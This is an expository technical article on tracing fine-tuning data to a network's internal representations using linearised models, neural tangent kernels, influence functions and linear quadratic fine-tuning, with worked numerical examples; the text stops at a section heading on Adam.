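# Tracing fine-tuning data to internal representations with linearised models and influence functions

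## Background: fine-tuning, hidden states and influence functions

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already had longer, more general training. It changes the network's outputs and the intermediate quantities from which the network computes them. Someone who has fine-tuned a language model on five thousand examples may want to know which of them changed what the model represents internally. Suppose the model now gives careless medical advice, and an internal signal that accompanies careless answers has grown stronger. Forty bad examples may have strengthened the signal, or most of the dataset may have contributed a little at a time.

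The obvious way to measure a training example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without that example and recording what changes. Doing this for each of five thousand examples takes five thousand training runs. Influence functions require less computation because they start from one trained model and use calculus to estimate what removing each example would have done. The estimate treats the network as if it responded linearly to small changes in its weights. Real networks do so only approximately, and how useful the estimates are depends on how good the approximation is.

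### Networks, training and hidden states

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. We write $f(x; w)$ for its output on input $x$ with weights $w$. An image classifier outputs a score for each class. A language model takes text as input and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. Its gradient is the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights, and each derivative is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, then repeats this with other examples, often many thousands of times.

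Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model is trained to predict the next token over a huge body of text, or an image model is trained to classify a large collection of photographs. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, $w_0$, and continues training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. It may adjust every weight. LoRA, a common method that trains far fewer parameters, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a low-rank addition to selected weight matrices.

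A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. The hidden state at a layer is the vector of activations the network computes there for a given input. It depends on the weights as well as the input, so fine-tuning changes the hidden state for the same sentence. Some directions in this vector space track a property that people can name, such as whether an answer is malicious. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on hidden states, can find such a concept direction. Projecting the hidden state onto the direction gives a single number, and claims about what the model represents are usually claims about such numbers.

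### The linearised model and the neural tangent kernel

If the weights move only a little from $w_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the effect on the output:

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x; w) = f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0).$$

This is the linearised model. The first term is the original network's output, which stays fixed during training. The second multiplies the change in each weight by the output's sensitivity to that weight, and sums the products. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) expands around the random weights from which training from scratch begins. For fine-tuning, it is natural to expand around the pre-trained weights instead, as *LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020) does.

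A linearised model is linear in its weights but not necessarily in its inputs. For example, expanding the one-weight network $f(x; w) = \tanh(wx)$ to first order around $w_0 = 1$ gives $\tanh(x) + x(1 - \tanh^2 x)(w - 1)$, which is a straight line as a function of $w$ but a curve as a function of $x$. At $x = 1$, raising the weight to 1.1 gives a true output of 0.800 and a linearised output of 0.804. Raising it to 2 gives 0.964 and 1.18, and the second value is impossible for the original network because tanh is always below 1. The approximation is good near $w_0$ but can be very poor further away, so its accuracy after fine-tuning depends largely on how far the weights move and how sharply the network's output curves as they change.

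One gradient step shows what the linearised model has to do with training data. Let the step use a single example with input $x_i$, let $\eta$ be the step size, and let $\ell'_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on that example. The weights move by $-\eta\, \ell'_i \nabla_w f(x_i; w_0)$. Put this into the formula above, and the output on some other input $x$ moves by

$$-\eta\, \ell'_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \nabla_w f(x; w_0) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_i; w_0).$$

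The inner product $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced. It measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. When the two inputs have perpendicular gradients, training on one does not change the output on the other. When the inner product is negative, a step that raises the first output lowers the second, as happens in the one-weight network whenever the two inputs have opposite signs. For a network with several outputs, each entry of the kernel is a small matrix with the same interpretation.

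In an ordinary network, the gradients change as the weights move, so the kernel at the end of training differs from the kernel at the start. Jacot and colleagues proved that this drift vanishes as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Lee and colleagues showed that in this limit, with a small enough learning rate, the network's weights follow the same path under gradient descent as those of its linearised model. Training shows kernel behaviour when the network changes almost linearly with its weights and its gradients stay almost fixed. The theorems assume random initial weights and very wide layers. A pre-trained network of finite width satisfies neither condition, so experiments are needed to determine whether its fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour.

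The same expansion applies to hidden states. The hidden state $h(x; w)$ takes the place of the output, and the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every weight, takes the place of the gradient. The change in the hidden state is then roughly $J(x)(w - w_0)$. Jacot and colleagues point out in a remark on their proof that as the layers widen, each activation moves less and less during training, although the activations together still move enough for the lower layers to learn. Single units in a very wide network might therefore appear unchanged, but a projection onto a direction adds up small shifts across many units and can register a change too small to see in any one of them.

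### The influence function

An influence function estimates how the finished model would differ if one training example had been given slightly more weight, whereas a gradient step describes a single moment in training.

Let $L(z, w)$ be the loss on example $z$, and let $w^*$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Now add the loss on $z$ once more, multiplied by a small number $\epsilon$, and minimise again. The optimum shifts to a new place $w^*(\epsilon)$. At any smooth minimum the gradient is zero, so the gradient of the average loss plus $\epsilon$ times the gradient of $L(z, \cdot)$ must vanish at $w^*(\epsilon)$. Differentiating that condition at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

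$$H\, \frac{dw^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_w L(z, w^*) = 0, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \frac{dw^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_w L(z, w^*),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. A list of shifts in a billion weights is of little use to anybody, so the last step is to choose a measured quantity $M(w)$ and apply the chain rule:

$$I_M(z) = -\nabla_w M(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L(z, w^*).$$

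This is the general influence formula. Removing an example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in $M$ is $-I_M(z)/n$.

The formula can be read from right to left, starting with the gradient $\nabla_w L(z, w^*)$, which is the push that the example exerts on the weights. It is large when the model still gets the example badly wrong and close to zero when the fit is good. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a movement of the weights. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. The weights move little in directions of high curvature, where a small movement would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data, and much further in directions where that loss would barely change. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the same push moves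 the weights ten thousand times further in the second. The gradient of $M$ then picks out the part of the movement that affects the measured quantity.

The influence formula is approximate even in a very simple case. Suppose the model is a single number fitted to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 by least squares, so that $w^*$ is their mean, 4. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the mean by 1.5, but the mean actually falls by 2. The error arises because the formula is a linear approximation at $\epsilon = 0$, and removing one of four examples is a large change. With a thousand values, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

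Nothing in the derivation ties $M$ to the loss on a test example, the usual choice. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the formula for any measurable function of the weights, such as a logit, and all that the chain rule requires is that the function be differentiable. It may equally be a hidden activation. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, take the projection of the hidden state onto a concept direction $v$. The gradient of that projection is $J(x)^\top v$, and the influence becomes

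$$I_v(z) = -v^\top J(x)\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L(z, w^*).$$

This expression connects a single fine-tuning example to an internal representation. The example changes the weights, the rest of the data limits that change, the change in weights alters the hidden state on input $x$, and $v$ selects the component of interest.

The influence function and the NTK are closely related. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix and taking $M$ to be a single output reduces the influence formula to $-\ell'_i K(x, x_i)$, the effect of one gradient step per unit of step size. The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other examples affect the resulting change in the weights. The two approximations also have different expansion points. The linearised model expands the network around the weights where fine-tuning began, while an influence function expands around the weights where it ended, so one can be accurate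 when the other is poor.

### Why the inverse is the hard part

A model with $p$ weights has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. For a billion weights, that is $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store or invert. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples. LoRA reduces $p$, but with ten million trainable weights the Hessian still has $10^{14}$ entries.

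Two shortcuts make the computation possible. First, it requires only the product of $H^{-1}$ with a vector, which iterative methods can approximate without constructing the matrix explicitly. Second, there are usually few measured quantities and many training examples, so it is more efficient to compute the product of $H^{-1}$ with $\nabla_w M$ once for each measured quantity, then take its inner product with each example's gradient. Even iterative methods are slow for large language models, so Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, an approximation that breaks the curvature of each layer into small matrices.

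The derivation also assumes a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. A large network generally has many minima, its training usually stops before reaching any of them, and its Hessian may have no inverse. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix and add damping. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but drops the curvature of the network with respect to its weights, which amounts to linearising the model around the trained weights. Damping adds a positive constant to the diagonal, which guarantees an inverse and penalises moving the weights. With these changes, the formula describes the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), named in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), rather than retraining.

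### From robust statistics to language models

Influence functions are older than deep learning. Bae and colleagues trace them to Frank Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot badly distort. They also trace them to Dennis Cook's work later that decade on identifying the observations that a fitted regression depended on. A related method, the infinitesimal jackknife, goes back to Louis Jaeckel in 1972. The datasets were tiny. Koh and Liang mention a 1980 example with 24 data points and ten parameters, small enough that the exact answer could be computed with little need for approximation.

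Koh and Liang brought influence functions into modern machine learning in 2017, using a computation that avoids explicit matrix inversion and so made them feasible for neural networks. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied them to large language models, but only to pre-training. Anthropic's companion post, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), named fine-tuning as the next step because the company's alignment methods rely on it and any fine-tuning objective could have surprising consequences.

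### What moved, and which example moved it

There are two ways to study what training data did to a model's internals. One is to estimate the influence of training examples, and the other is to run the same inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, covers the first under training data attribution, the search for examples that shaped a behaviour, and the second under model diffing, the search for features or circuits that differ between two models.

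Comparing hidden states before and after fine-tuning measures the change that training actually produced. It requires no Hessian or assumption of linearity, and it can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. But it gives only one difference for the whole fine-tuning run, which combines the effects of all five thousand examples. An influence score is specific to one example. It estimates how a quantity chosen in advance would have differed if the model had been trained on slightly different data.

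An influence score estimates how much a hidden state would change if an example were deleted from the training data, not the example's share of the change observed during training. The second method therefore cannot replace the first. If a dataset contains the same sentence twice and that sentence produces a large shift in some hidden state, each copy contributed half of the shift during training. Yet deleting either copy might change very little, since the other would still produce the shift. A large shift can therefore occur without any influential example, and this should be expected in a dataset full of near-duplicates.

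Eight cases test these ideas. Achille and colleagues fine-tune an image classifier as a linearised model from the outset, so a closed-form solution gives the effect of each example. They test whether such a model performs as well as one fine-tuned in the ordinary way. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) examines whether language models show kernel behaviour during ordinary fine-tuning. An experiment with Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, uses a single sentence as the training set each time, so the source of any change is known. Bae and colleagues examine what influence functions estimate when a network is not linear. Two methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, bear on whether these estimates are practical to compute for a large model.

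The remaining cases concern the network's internal representations and components. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) replaces the test loss with a score for a single internal unit, such as an attention head. It checks the result by deleting or repeating the examples the method selects while training Pythia, a family of small open language models. The study covers pre-training, so it does not test the method on fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues use fine-tuned models to test whether influence on a concept direction finds the examples responsible for a bad trait. The last case directly compares hidden states before and after fine-tuning. Influence estimates would have to match this measurement to replace it.

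## Linear quadratic fine-tuning: influence from a closed-form solution

Linear quadratic fine-tuning (LQF) is Achille and colleagues' method for training a linearised image classifier. Earlier linearised networks had classified images only slightly better than a pre-trained network with a new last layer, so there was little practical reason to use one. LQF is attractive because, with a suitable loss, a linearised model has a single best setting of its weights, which can be calculated with a formula. Applying the formula to the same data minus one example gives the weights that leave-one-out retraining of this model would have reached, without the need to retrain it.

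### One optimum, given by a formula

Take a network with a single output, and let $\delta = w - w_0$ be the change in its weights. On training example $i$, the pre-trained network makes an error of $r_i = y_i - f(x_i; w_0)$, and its output has the gradient $g_i = \nabla_w f(x_i; w_0)$. The linearised model shifts this output by $g_i^\top \delta$, which leaves an error of $r_i - g_i^\top \delta$. LQF minimises the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty on the weight change:

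$$\sum_i (r_i - g_i^\top \delta)^2 + \lambda \|\delta\|^2.$$

This expression is quadratic in $\delta$, so its derivative is linear in $\delta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a system of linear equations with the solution

$$\delta^* = H^{-1} \sum_i g_i r_i, \qquad H = \sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

This is ridge regression with the network's gradients as the input features. The matrix $H$ is half the Hessian of the loss, and the factor of 2 cancels. The penalty acts as damping, which makes $H$ invertible and the optimum unique. As Achille and colleagues point out, the penalty pulls the weights towards $w_0$, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. A model fine-tuned on no data is therefore the pre-trained network.

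Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, would also have a unique optimum with this penalty, but the equations for that optimum are not linear in $\delta$ and have no closed-form solution.

Training an ordinary network twice on the same examples with different random seeds can produce different weights, so leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of the seed as well as that of the removed example. LQF avoids this problem because it has only one solution for each training set, whatever the order of the data. Achille and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting MIT-67, a dataset of indoor scenes, into 30 instalments of 178 images. LQF continued from its previous weights after each instalment and stayed close to the accuracy of a network retrained from scratch on all the images so far. Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse under the same routine because it got stuck in poor local minima.

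### Getting a linearised network to train

The formula for $\delta^*$ can't be evaluated directly because $H$ is too large, with a row for each of tens of millions of weights. Achille and colleagues therefore train by gradient descent, which converges to $\delta^*$ if the learning rate decays suitably. They use ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, pre-trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs.

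The squared loss helps with training as well as with the algebra. Normalisation layers keep the outputs of an ordinary network within bounds, but the output of a linearised model is a sum of tens of millions of products and can grow very large. It then saturates the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities for the cross-entropy loss, and only the last layer learns effectively. A squared loss keeps moving the output back towards its target. When Achille and colleagues removed the components of LQF one at a time, replacing the squared loss with cross-entropy raised the test error most.

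Linear quadratic fine-tuning also replaces ResNet-50's ReLU activations with Leaky-ReLU. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When a unit outputs zero, the gradient with respect to the weights that feed it is also zero. In ordinary training, the unit can become active again as other weights change. A linearised model only uses the gradients at $w_0$, so a unit that outputs zero for some input at the start contributes nothing for that input throughout training. Leaky-ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant, which lets some gradient through. It is also closer to a straight line near zero, so the Taylor expansion is more accurate there. Of the changes tested, this one made the smallest difference. Converting the network took one extra pass over ImageNet.

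The remaining difficulty is that the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. A learning rate small enough for the steep directions makes hardly any progress in the flat ones. At the pre-trained weights, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature was about 1,482. During ordinary fine-tuning, the network moved to a region where the ratio was only 180. LQF cannot move to such a region because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere. Preconditioning remedies this by multiplying each gradient by an approximate inverse of $H$. A single step would reach the optimum if it used the exact inverse and the gradient of the whole loss.

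Achille and colleagues approximate the inverse with K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the curvature matrix from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its output. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, explain that K-FAC is approximate because it averages the two over the dataset separately, while the exact matrix requires the average of their product. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace one with a trillion. Because the curvature in LQF never changes, these matrices need to be computed only once.

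K-FAC affects how quickly training approaches the optimum but not where the optimum is. Adam, a more common optimiser, gave similar test errors. But Adam does not provide the approximate inverse of $H$ needed to calculate influence.

### Leaving out one example

Suppose that example $i$ had never been in the training set. The sum $\sum_j g_j r_j$ loses the term $g_i r_i$, and $H$ loses $g_i g_i^\top$. Let $e_i = r_i - g_i^\top \delta^*$ be the error that the fully trained model still makes on the example. Substituting the old solution $\delta^*$ into the new equations leaves a mismatch of exactly $g_i e_i$, so the new solution is

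$$\delta^*_{-i} = \delta^* - (H - g_i g_i^\top)^{-1} g_i e_i.$$

This seems to require a new matrix inverse for every example. A standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, expresses the new inverse in terms of the old one, and the effect of having example $i$ in the training set becomes

$$\delta^* - \delta^*_{-i} = \frac{H^{-1} g_i e_i}{1 - q_i}, \qquad q_i = g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

The number $q_i$ is the leverage of example $i$. It lies between 0 and 1 and is the amount by which the model's prediction on that example rises when its target $y_i$ rises by 1. An example with many near-duplicates has low leverage. An example whose gradient points in a direction that no other example covers has high leverage, at least when the penalty is weak.

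Without the denominator, this is the plain influence estimate for the linearised model. The plain estimate uses $e_i$, the error that remains after the model has learned from the example. Dividing by $1 - q_i$ turns $e_i$ into the error the model would have made on the example without training on it. The plain estimate is therefore always too small, by a fraction equal to the leverage. It is 1% too small when the leverage is 0.01, and only a tenth of the correct size when the leverage is 0.9. The problem is worst when the model has memorised its training set, because every $e_i$ is then close to zero. Every plain estimate is also close to zero, even though removing an example might change the model considerably.

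Multiplying the weight change by the Jacobian of a hidden state gives the example's effect on that hidden state:

$$\frac{J(x) H^{-1} g_i e_i}{1 - q_i}.$$

Achille and colleagues apply the method only to outputs, but the derivation works for any quantity that is linear in the weights. The linearised hidden state, $h(x; w_0) + J(x)\delta$, and the linearised output are separate expansions that use the same $\delta$. The later layers do not compute the linearised output from the linearised hidden state.

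### A network with two weights

The network $f(x) = v \cdot u \cdot x$ is small enough to work through by hand. Its hidden state is $u \cdot x$. Pre-training set $u_0 = 1$ and $v_0 = 2$, so the pre-trained network doubles its input. The fine-tuning data are the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4), and the penalty is $\lambda = 15$. The pre-trained network gets the second pair right, but its output for the first is too low by 1.

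The gradient of the output with respect to $(u, v)$ is $(2x, x)$, which is (2, 1) for the first pair and (4, 2) for the second. This gives

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 35 & 10 \\ 10 & 20 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying (2, 1) by this matrix gives (80, 40), which is 40 times the original, so $H^{-1}$ divides any vector in this direction by 40. Only the first pair starts with an error, so $\sum_i g_i r_i$ is (2, 1), and the solution moves $(u, v)$ by (0.05, 0.025). At $x = 1$, the output rises from 2 to 2.125 and the hidden state from 1 to 1.05.

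Without the second pair, the factor is 20 instead of 40, and the weights move twice as far, by (0.1, 0.05). The output at $x = 1$ is then 2.25 and the hidden state 1.10. Including the second pair lowers the output by 0.125 and the hidden state by 0.05, even though the pre-trained network had no error on that pair and it would have contributed nothing to the first gradient step. The second pair has this effect because fitting the first pair pushes the output at $x = 2$ above the target of 4, and the resulting error limits how far the weights move.

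The leave-one-out formula gives the same answer without retraining. After training on both pairs, the output at $x = 2$ is 4.25, so $e_2 = -0.25$. The plain influence estimate is $-0.25 \times (4, 2)/40 = (-0.025, -0.0125)$, half of the true effect. The second pair's leverage is $(4^2 + 2^2)/40 = 0.5$, and dividing the estimate by $1 - 0.5$ gives the full effect of $(-0.05, -0.025)$. The corrected error, $-0.25/0.5 = -0.5$, matches the error of the model trained without the second pair, which outputs 4.5 at $x = 2$.

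These figures are exact for the linearised model. Minimising the same loss with the original nonlinear network gives hidden states of 1.050 and 1.101, so the second pair's true effect in that network is −0.051. The approximation is this good because the penalty keeps the weights close to where they started. With $\lambda = 1$ the weights move further, and the effect is −0.256 in the linearised model and −0.233 in the original network.

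### Dividing a hidden-state shift among examples

The closed-form solution also allows a different calculation, which starts from the shift that fine-tuning produced and divides it among the training examples. At the optimum, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the combined push of the examples, so $\lambda \delta^* = \sum_i g_i e_i$. Dividing by $\lambda$ and multiplying by the Jacobian gives

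$$J(x)\delta^* = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_i J(x) g_i e_i.$$

Each term belongs to one example, and the terms add up exactly to the whole shift. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proved a similar result for the last layer of a deep network whose training penalises that layer's squared weights. Yeh, Kim and colleagues used the result to examine a classifier that had mistaken an antelope for a deer. Many of the training images that counted most strongly against "antelope" showed antelopes with other animals and were labelled as the other animal. In a linearised network, the same argument covers the weights of every layer. Because LQF penalises distance from $w_0$, the sum accounts only for the change due to fine-tuning.

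In the two-weight network, the remaining errors are 0.875 on the first pair and −0.25 on the second. The hidden state at $x = 1$ depends only on $u$, so the first pair contributes $2 \times 0.875/15$, or +0.117, and the second contributes $4 \times (-0.25)/15$, or −0.067. The table compares these shares with the leave-one-out effects.

| Training pair | Share of the hidden-state shift | Leave-one-out effect |
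|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | +0.117 | +0.050 |
| (2, 4) | −0.067 | −0.050 |
| Sum | +0.050 | 0.000 |

The columns differ because deleting an example changes the contributions of the others. Deleting the second pair removes its contribution of −0.067. The model then fits the first pair better because the second no longer counteracts it, so the first pair's error falls from 0.875 to 0.75 and its contribution drops from 0.117 to 0.100. The hidden state therefore rises by 0.05 instead of 0.067. Deleting the first pair removes both contributions, because the second pair only counteracts the effect of the first.

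Duplicates increase the difference between an example's share of the shift and its leave-one-out effect. With two copies of (1, 3) as the training set and $\lambda = 1$, the hidden state shifts by 0.364 and each copy's share is 0.182, but deleting one copy reduces the shift by only 0.030. Explaining a change that has already happened requires the shares, while deciding which data to delete requires the leave-one-out effects.

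The shares are exact but can be misleading. No multiple of $x$ fits both (1, 3) and (2, 4), so when the penalty is weak, the two pairs have large shares of opposite sign. Reducing $\lambda$ from 15 to 1 changes their shares to +1.615 and −1.538, while the total shift is only 0.077. Large shares of opposite sign may therefore reflect a conflict between examples more than a large effect on the hidden state.

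### How exact the influence estimates are

Achille and colleagues write that, unlike influence functions, their analysis "can be done without approximation since our loss is quadratic". The formula is exact, but the values they compute from it are approximate because they estimate the inverse of $H$ with K-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and only approximates the curvature within each layer.

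The published leverage correction also contains an error. The derivation in *Supplementary Material for LQF* (2021) uses the Sherman–Morrison formula with the signs for adding an example, although the calculation removes one. The resulting factor is below 1 when it should be above 1. In the two-weight network, it would reduce the plain estimate from half of the true effect to a third. When every example has low leverage, both the correct and incorrect factors are close to 1, so the error hardly matters. But fine-tuning often involves tens of millions of weights and a small dataset, such as the 1,020 training images of Oxford Flowers, so many examples may have high leverage unless the penalty is strong.

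Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested dividing each example's influence by the correct denominator, one minus its leverage. They trained logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers, on fixed features of images, emails and sounds. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, refitted the models and compared the actual changes with the predictions. Plain influence functions typically underestimated the changes, while the rescaled predictions were close to the refitted results on all five datasets. The correction mattered most when the number of features was comparable to or greater than the number of examples, and it made little difference under a strong penalty.

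Logistic regression is already linear, so those experiments do not show whether a closed-form calculation can predict the behaviour of a nonlinear network. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested this with two-layer ReLU networks of 10,000 to 80,000 hidden units. They trained the networks in the ordinary way on 5,000 images from two classes, with a squared loss and a penalty on the distance from the initial weights, and then retrained them without individual images. The leave-one-out effects they calculated from the neural tangent kernel had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the real ones, and the correlation rose with width. They also proved that the plain estimate becomes less accurate as the penalty weakens. The agreement is impressive, but the theory should work best for very wide, shallow networks like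 these.

### Accuracy on image classification

An exact account of a linearised network is of limited use if the network classifies badly. Achille and colleagues compared LQF with ordinary fine-tuning of the same architecture on ten datasets. The table gives the test errors, in per cent, on seven of them for both methods and for retraining only the last layer.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | LQF | Last layer only |
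|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (varied objects) | 14.1 | 14.5 | 15.7 |
| Oxford Pets | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Chest X-Ray | 4.6 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8 | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 19.6 | 24.0 | 29.2 |
| Aircrafts | 14.5 | 34.5 | 54.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6 | 27.1 | 47.3 |

On Caltech-256 and Oxford Pets, LQF is nearly as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning. Across the ten datasets, its median error was 12% higher in relative terms than that of ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 47% higher for the earlier linearised method of *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning* (2020). LQF also tended to beat ordinary fine-tuning when each class had only a few training images. But it made about one and a half times as many errors on chest X-rays, so Achille and colleagues are generous in describing the results on all the general datasets as comparable. On aircraft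 and cars, LQF made more than twice as many errors as ordinary fine-tuning.

Even if an LQF network and an ordinarily fine-tuned network were equally accurate, they might not have learned the same things from the same examples. Two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes and have quite different hidden states. The influence calculation is for the LQF network, so applying it to the ordinarily fine-tuned one requires evidence that the two respond to data in similar ways.

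Achille and colleagues tested whether the calculation identifies important examples for LQF itself. Using a measure from *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information* (2021), they scored each training image in Oxford Flowers by how much removing it should change the network's outputs on a validation set, on average. Flowers that are easy to confuse, such as English marigolds and Barbeton daisies, scored highest. Near-duplicates and flowers with a distinctive shape, such as orchids, scored low. Accuracy fell faster when they removed the highest-scoring images and retrained than when they did the same with the lowest-scoring images.

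This result supports the ranking, at least at its two ends. It is weaker evidence for the size of each estimate, because the test removed images in groups and did not compare each predicted effect with the result of retraining. A method that underestimated every effect by half could still pass, because its ranking would be unchanged.

### Why linearisation fails far from pre-training

LQF does worst on tasks that differ most from ImageNet classification. This is partly because harder adaptations need larger weight changes, which make the expansion less accurate. The linearised model is also limited because it is a linear classifier whose input features, the gradients at $w_0$, stay fixed whatever weights it learns. If the gradients for two similar car models are almost the same, it can separate them only with very large weight changes, which the penalty discourages. Ordinary fine-tuning changes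 the gradients as it goes and can develop features that the pre-trained network lacked.

A linearised model can completely miss a change in representation. If $v_0$ were 0 instead of 2 in the two-weight network, the output would have a zero gradient with respect to $u$. Fine-tuning the linearised model would then never change $u$ or the hidden state, whatever the training data. If the network itself were fine-tuned, the first few steps would change $v$, after which $u$ would have a nonzero gradient and the hidden state would start to change.

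The same reasoning suggests that better features at $w_0$ should help. When Achille and colleagues replaced the average of the last layer's features over the image with their covariance, which preserves more detail, LQF's error fell from 27.1% to 16.3% on cars and from 34.5% to 29.2% on aircraft. Both errors were still well above those of ordinary fine-tuning. Achille and colleagues also suggest keeping a collection of pre-trained models and starting from the one closest to the new task. By contrast, on Stanford Dogs, where many images resemble ImageNet's, retraining only the last layer gave the lowest error of all.

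### Later uses of linearised fine-tuning

Several later methods rely on being able to predict how changes to the data affect a linearised model. *DIVA* (2021) uses the closed-form solution to optimise the training set. *DLCFT* (2022) applies linearisation and a squared loss to continual learning, in which tasks arrive one after another. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (2023) extends the approach to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

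Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular training data on request, is the practical task closest to leave-one-out influence. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) first trains a neural network on public data in the ordinary way, then linearises it before training on users' data. Deleting a user's data is then a convex problem with a closed-form solution. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) uses the same kind of network and reports competitive accuracy on the remaining data after deleting a random 10% of the examples or a whole class. Both methods train a linearised network, so they don't depend on whether an ordinary network behaves linearly.

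Most of the recent interest comes from task arithmetic, which fine-tunes copies of one model on different tasks and then adds or subtracts the weight changes to combine or remove abilities. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning theory, reports that task arithmetic works better with linearised fine-tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a second task's weight change $\tau$ can disturb the representations that the first task uses. Porrello and colleagues measure this disturbance in the last layer. In a linearised model it is $J(x)\tau$ times a scaling coefficient, and they penalise its squared size during training. The worked example uses the same product of Jacobian and weight change, but they calculate it for a whole task. With a squared loss and a plain distance penalty, the division by example described above would split this product among the task's training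 examples.

*Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that linearised models take roughly twice as much compute to train and run as ordinary ones, and may perform worse on individual tasks. Sommariva and colleagues therefore train a linearised model and an ordinary one together, and push the ordinary model to match the linearised model's activations in its last hidden layer. The ordinary model keeps much of the linearised model's behaviour when weight changes are added. It outperforms the linearised model at task arithmetic and takes no more compute to run than any other fine-tuned network.

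A simpler way to keep an ordinary network close to its linearised model is to penalise the distance between its weights and their pre-trained values, as LQF does. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that such a penalty brings the network closer to its linearised model.

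## Whether language models fine-tune like linear models

LQF trains the linearised model, but most people who fine-tune a language model train the network itself. Malladi and colleagues tested how closely the two agree on 14 language tasks and found that it depended on the task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues brought the two models closer by penalising distance from the pre-trained weights, and proved a bound on the remaining gap. Neither study computed the influence of any training example, but both help to judge whether such a computation would be accurate.

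### The two conditions for kernel behaviour

Let $w_t$ be the weights after training step $t$. Malladi and colleagues define kernel behaviour by two conditions. The linearity condition is that each step changes the output by roughly the amount that the current gradient predicts:

$$f(x; w_t) - f(x; w_{t-1}) \approx \nabla_w f(x; w_{t-1}) \cdot (w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

The fixed-gradient condition is that the gradient stays close to its pre-trained value throughout training:

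$$\nabla_w f(x; w_t) \approx \nabla_w f(x; w_0).$$

Any smooth network meets the linearity condition if the learning rate is small enough, just as any short stretch of a circle is nearly straight. This holds even if the network's gradients at the end of training are very different from those at the start. The fixed-gradient condition is harder to meet because it requires every step to follow the same linear function.

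When both conditions hold, the neural tangent kernel at the pre-trained weights describes the whole of training. Suppose that step $t$ uses a single example $x_t$, and let $\ell'_t$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on that example. Adding up the steps gives

$$f(x; w_T) - f(x; w_0) \approx -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell'_t\, K(x, x_t).$$

Each term belongs to one training example, so summing an example's terms gives its share of the total change in the output. The kernel requires gradients only at the pre-trained weights, and the derivatives $\ell'_t$ are easy to record during training. As in LQF, this share is not the example's leave-one-out effect.

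### A kernel for Adam

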